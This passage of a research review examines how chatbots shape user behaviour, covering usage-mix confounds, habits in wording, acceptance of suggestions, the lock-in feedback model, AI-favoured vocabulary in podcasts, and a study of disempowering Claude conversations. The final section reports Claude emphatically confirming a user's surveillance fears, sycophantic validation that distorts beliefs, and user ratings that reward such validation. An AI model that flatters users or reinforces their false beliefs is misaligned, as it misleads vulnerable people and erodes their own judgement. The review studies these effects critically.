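| Newcomers | 40 | 60 | 4.4 |
| Everyone in June | 120 | 80 | 3.6 |

The average rises by 29%, although no user's behavior has changed. Even if the January users had each cut their messages by 10%, the June average would be 3.46, still well above January's. If the company had released a new model in the spring, it could easily have concluded that the model made people write more.

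In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) found a similar pattern in Microsoft's Bing Copilot. They compared daily samples of all conversations with the full histories of about 12,000 people who appeared to be new users between April and September 2024. Messages per conversation rose about 1.5-fold in the daily samples but fell among people who used the chatbot on 11 to 25 days. Individual users' sentences got 6% to 10% longer, but population-wide changes were typically about three times as large as changes within users. Most of the difference came from newcomers, who behaved differently from earlier users from the start.

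Following the same people solves this problem, but their average can still hide changes in opposite directions. The average may also barely move if a chatbot strongly affects only a few people. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) fitted a trend line for each heavy user, tracking signs of emotional use such as pet names. Most trends were flat or falling, but a minority of users showed more of these signs over time.

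### Wording settles early

People might also write differently because they learn what works. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) reports that later prompts tended to be longer, more structured and more explicit about format, and suggests users' growing familiarity as a reason. A changing mix of users could produce the same pattern, and the Copilot data suggest that individuals learn less than comparisons of earlier and later prompts imply.

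In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) followed 7,955 ChatGPT users in the WildChat collection. They separated the request in each conversation's opening message from the wording around it, such as "please" or "can you". Regular users kept making new kinds of request, about two for every three conversations, but they settled on two to four ways of wording requests within about five conversations.

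Users did not become more alike in how they framed their first messages. This is some evidence against ChatGPT strongly pushing everyone towards one way of asking, but people could still converge in their opinions or in what they write later in a conversation.

Early wording predicted later wording. People who wrote "please" in their first five conversations used it in 29% of later ones, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. Zhu and colleagues attribute this partly to priming, in which early choices become habits, but polite people may simply be polite throughout. To separate the two, they fitted the regression

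logit(p) = β₀ + β₁ · Prime + β₂ · k + b

Here p is the probability that a user includes a word in conversation k, Prime is 1 if the user included it early, and b is the user's baseline. The estimated effect of Prime was very large. But Prime and b each have a single value per user, and users with a high baseline are most likely to have used the word early. The regression therefore can't distinguish a habit that began by chance from a trait the user already had.

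Two further results show why a change that coincides with a new model is hard to interpret. When 246 of the users moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, their wording became more varied again, perhaps because they were exploring or because they saved different tasks for the stronger model. People whose early wording was more varied also kept using the service for longer, so their share of the remaining users will grow as others leave, even if nobody's writing changes.

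### Accepting the model's suggestions

A model's effect on its next input is easiest to see when the model offers something and the user accepts. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) collected the ChatGPT histories of 300 people, who had obtained them by using their legal right to their own data. The researchers used GPT-4o to classify whether each reply ended with a suggestion or a request for information, and whether the user went along with it. Users went along with one in 18.3% of exchanges and declined or ignored one in 24.6%, so they went along with about 43% of the suggestions and requests.

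About 11% of conversations contained at least one successful attempt before OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and almost 50% did afterwards. More frequent suggestions could explain much of the rise, even if users were no more willing to follow them. An attempt also counts as successful when the user answers a necessary question, such as which country they live in.

Longer conversations would also raise the share of conversations in which users accept a suggestion. If users accept a suggestion in 10% of exchanges, a two-exchange conversation has a 19% chance of containing an acceptance, and a six-exchange conversation has a 47% chance. Length doesn't fully explain the increase, because the share of individual exchanges in which users accepted a suggestion also rose after GPT-4o. But longer conversations give the model more opportunities to succeed, which weakens the paper's suggestion that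 successful steering prolongs conversations.

The share of participants who treated ChatGPT as a companion at least once in a month rose from about 40% to nearly 70% after GPT-4o. New features may account for part of this rise, since GPT-4o brought more natural voice conversation, and people treated ChatGPT as a companion in 35.2% of audio exchanges, compared with 13.7% of other exchanges. Participants also needed at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days to be included, so the data leave out people who tried ChatGPT and gave up.

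One result suggests that users don't simply copy the model's manner. The share of ChatGPT's messages with humanlike expressions, such as "I am glad", doubled from about 30% to 60%, while the share of users' messages that treated ChatGPT like a person stayed between 20% and 30%. The measure for users is crude because it counts words such as "you" and "please", but if users had a strong tendency to copy, their share should still have risen.

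### The lock-in hypothesis

Small effects on individuals could add up if models learn from the people they influence. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that this feedback will eventually lead a population to settle on false beliefs that are hard to change. In their formal model, one AI and N − 1 people estimate the same unknown quantity. Each person makes noisy measurements and tells the AI what they believe. The AI combines these beliefs and reports the result to everyone.

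The error is that people treat the AI's report as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told it. Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight each person gives the AI's. Each time a piece of evidence goes round the loop, its weight is multiplied by

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂

If this product is at most 1, everyone's belief converges on the truth. If it is above 1, the weight of old evidence grows exponentially and outweighs new measurements, so the group becomes increasingly confident in a wrong answer. With 100 people and both weights at 0.11, the product is 1.21, and a piece of evidence counts 6.7 times as much after ten trips. With both weights at 0.09, the product is 0.81, and the evidence keeps only 12% of its weight after ten trips.

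The threshold looks easy to cross because the AI adds up everyone's certainty. If it averaged instead, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1) and the product would be λ₂, so lock-in would require people to trust the AI's belief more than their own. The AI's outputs in this model affect its later inputs, but it has neither an incentive nor a learned tendency to influence people.

Qiu and colleagues then had GPT-4.1-Nano play 100 people with opinions on topics from a Reddit debating forum. Another copy played an authority that read and summarized all their opinions, and the simulated people updated their views according to how much they had been told to trust it. On all four topics, opinions started out widely spread and ended up clustered near one extreme. Because the same model played both the people and the authority, its own biases may have contributed. Giving the authority a fixed opinion would help show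 how much of the clustering came from feedback between the authority and the people.

Their real-world test used about 838,000 WildChat conversations from 167,062 users. They extracted the concepts people mentioned and arranged them in a tree, with specific concepts grouped into broader ones. Their main measure of diversity takes random pairs of concepts and finds the smallest group that contains both. If T is the number of concepts in the whole tree and G the number in that group, then

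D = 1 − log E[T/G] / log T

D is 1 when pairs are unrelated and 0 when all concepts are identical. The main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most closely tied to morality, politics or religion.

Over the longer term, diversity on these subjects fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5. The stronger evidence comes from three dates when WildChat switched to a new model version. After each switch, the trend in the main measure turned downwards. With other measures, the evidence remained strong for two of the switches. For the third, several of the drops were no longer statistically significant, and one measure rose slightly.

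These figures still mix different people, so the researchers also ran regressions on the heaviest 1% of users, comparing each person with themselves. All six estimates of a version update's effect were negative, but only two were statistically significant (p = 0.035 and 0.030), and the main measure was not (p = 0.07). Neither significant result would remain so after a standard correction for testing six measures. Because the measures overlap, their agreement in sign is also weaker evidence than it seems. The two significant estimates were drops of about 0.1 per update, but the measures use different scales, so there is no single effect size.

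The test assumes that other influences change smoothly around a switch, but news events often don't. A single story can dominate political conversation overnight. WildChat's users are also unusual. Karnam and colleagues found that nearly 95% of users in a later, larger version had only one conversation, and Hicke and Tomlinson found that WildChat's users most resemble Copilot's heaviest users. Automated use is a serious problem in this data, but Qiu and colleagues did remove prompts that looked automated.

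Even if the new versions did narrow what people wrote about, that would establish only half of the loop. A new model could have this effect by refusing more requests or being better at certain tasks, without having learned anything from earlier users. If the loop were responsible, the ideas already most common in earlier users' messages should gain the most after an update, which would be a more specific test than falling diversity.

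Karnam and colleagues found that individuals discussed a wider range of topics over time, but this doesn't contradict lock-in. If a cook and a programmer both start asking about health, each covers more topics, but they also have more in common. To test for lock-in, researchers need to measure differences between people as well as variety within each person's messages.

### Words that spread and then faded

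Vocabulary shows a model's influence more clearly, because early versions of ChatGPT used some words far more often than people did. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) looked for these words in speech, where people can't paste in a chatbot's text. The updated study covers 824,634 podcast episodes recorded up to April 2026, which they screened for unscripted conversation.

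To estimate how often each word would have been used without ChatGPT, the researchers took a weighted blend of other words that ChatGPT doesn't favour and whose use had followed the same path before its release. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in 44% more science and technology podcast episodes than estimated, with a confidence interval of 22% to 63%. The effect was smaller elsewhere, at 9% in a general sample and slightly below zero in sports.

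The result doesn't depend on one word, since 28 of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most became more common relative to their estimates, 13 of them clearly so. The researchers found no comparable rise when they tested 28 earlier dates as if ChatGPT had come out then, so a long-running fashion for such words is an unlikely explanation. Some hosts may have said "delve" only to joke that chatbots overuse it, but that is less likely for words such as "meticulous". The study didn't follow individual speakers, so changes in who makes podcasts could still contribute to the rise. However, the rise in "delve" remained after the researchers removed the channels that used it most.

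A randomised experiment with 496 people makes direct influence more plausible. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". After a three-minute break, they described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word in 58% of descriptions and the alternative in 23%. Only 3% noticed the pattern in the chatbot's vocabulary. The test took place in the same session, so it doesn't show that the habit lasts.

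Use of "delve" later fell below its estimated level, by 15% in science and technology podcasts. By then the word was widely known as a sign of AI writing, and newer GPT models used it less. Yakura and colleagues suggest that people began to avoid it, though other words favoured by AI, including "boast" and "meticulous", stayed common. Qiu and colleagues' formal model doesn't include this kind of reaction, because the people in it never learn where the AI's beliefs come from. However, a shift in political opinion may be harder to recognise than a conspicuous verb.

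### Conversations that may disempower people

Aggregate trends in vocabulary are little help in understanding what happens when someone relies on a chatbot during a crisis. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, from one week in December 2025, for ones that could lead people to form false beliefs, make judgements that don't reflect their own values, or act in ways they wouldn't endorse. They call this disempowerment "potential" because a transcript rarely shows what someone values or does afterwards.

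One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of harm. The most common severe rating was for potential to distort beliefs, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases daily. More than 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human's, but this counts moderate and severe ratings as agreeing, so the rates of severe cases are approximate.

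About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three harms, compared with under 1% of those about software. In 0.048% of all conversations, users showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief. In another 0.018%, they had acted in ways they seemed to regret, often by sending a message that Claude had drafted. People who regret such a message may never tell Claude, so these figures are probably too low.

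When a conversation risked distorting beliefs, the problem usually escalated. A user might say they suspected someone was watching them, Claude would emphatically confirm it, and the user would then describe a larger conspiracy. Claude's confirmation may well have affected the next message, but these users were looking for validation, and some would have escalated after a neutral reply. Users also assigned Claude some of its most extreme roles. Some called it "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions, so the role by itself doesn't show that Claude had sought authority.

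To study trends, Sharma and colleagues used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common over that period, rising sharply around June 2025. Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 came out shortly before, but the rise continued over several months, so the releases alone can't explain it. A shift towards riskier subjects alone can't explain it either, because the rate also rose within those subjects.

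The mix of people who give ratings might explain more. Suppose 50 of 1,000 rated conversations are concerning. If better models lead to 400 fewer ratings about ordinary failures, the same 50 make up 8.3% instead of 5%. Users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems. The data track conversations rather than people, so they can't show whether anyone became more dependent on Claude over time.

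Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. They also did so when they seemed to have adopted a false belief, but not when they showed regret. People who seek validation are likely to reward it, and the records don't show how the same person would have rated a more cautious reply. The randomised trials partly address this, since people who had tried several chatbots most often preferred to continue with the sycophantic one.

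Training a model directly on these ratings would give it an incentive to validate users. To see whether Anthropic's usual training signal has the same problem, the researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies. They sampled up to 32 replies to each prompt and kept the one that a standard Anthropic reward model scored highest. This barely changed the rate of disempowering replies. The reward model therefore did little to discourage such replies, but it didn't favor them either, whereas the thumbs-up data suggest that users do.
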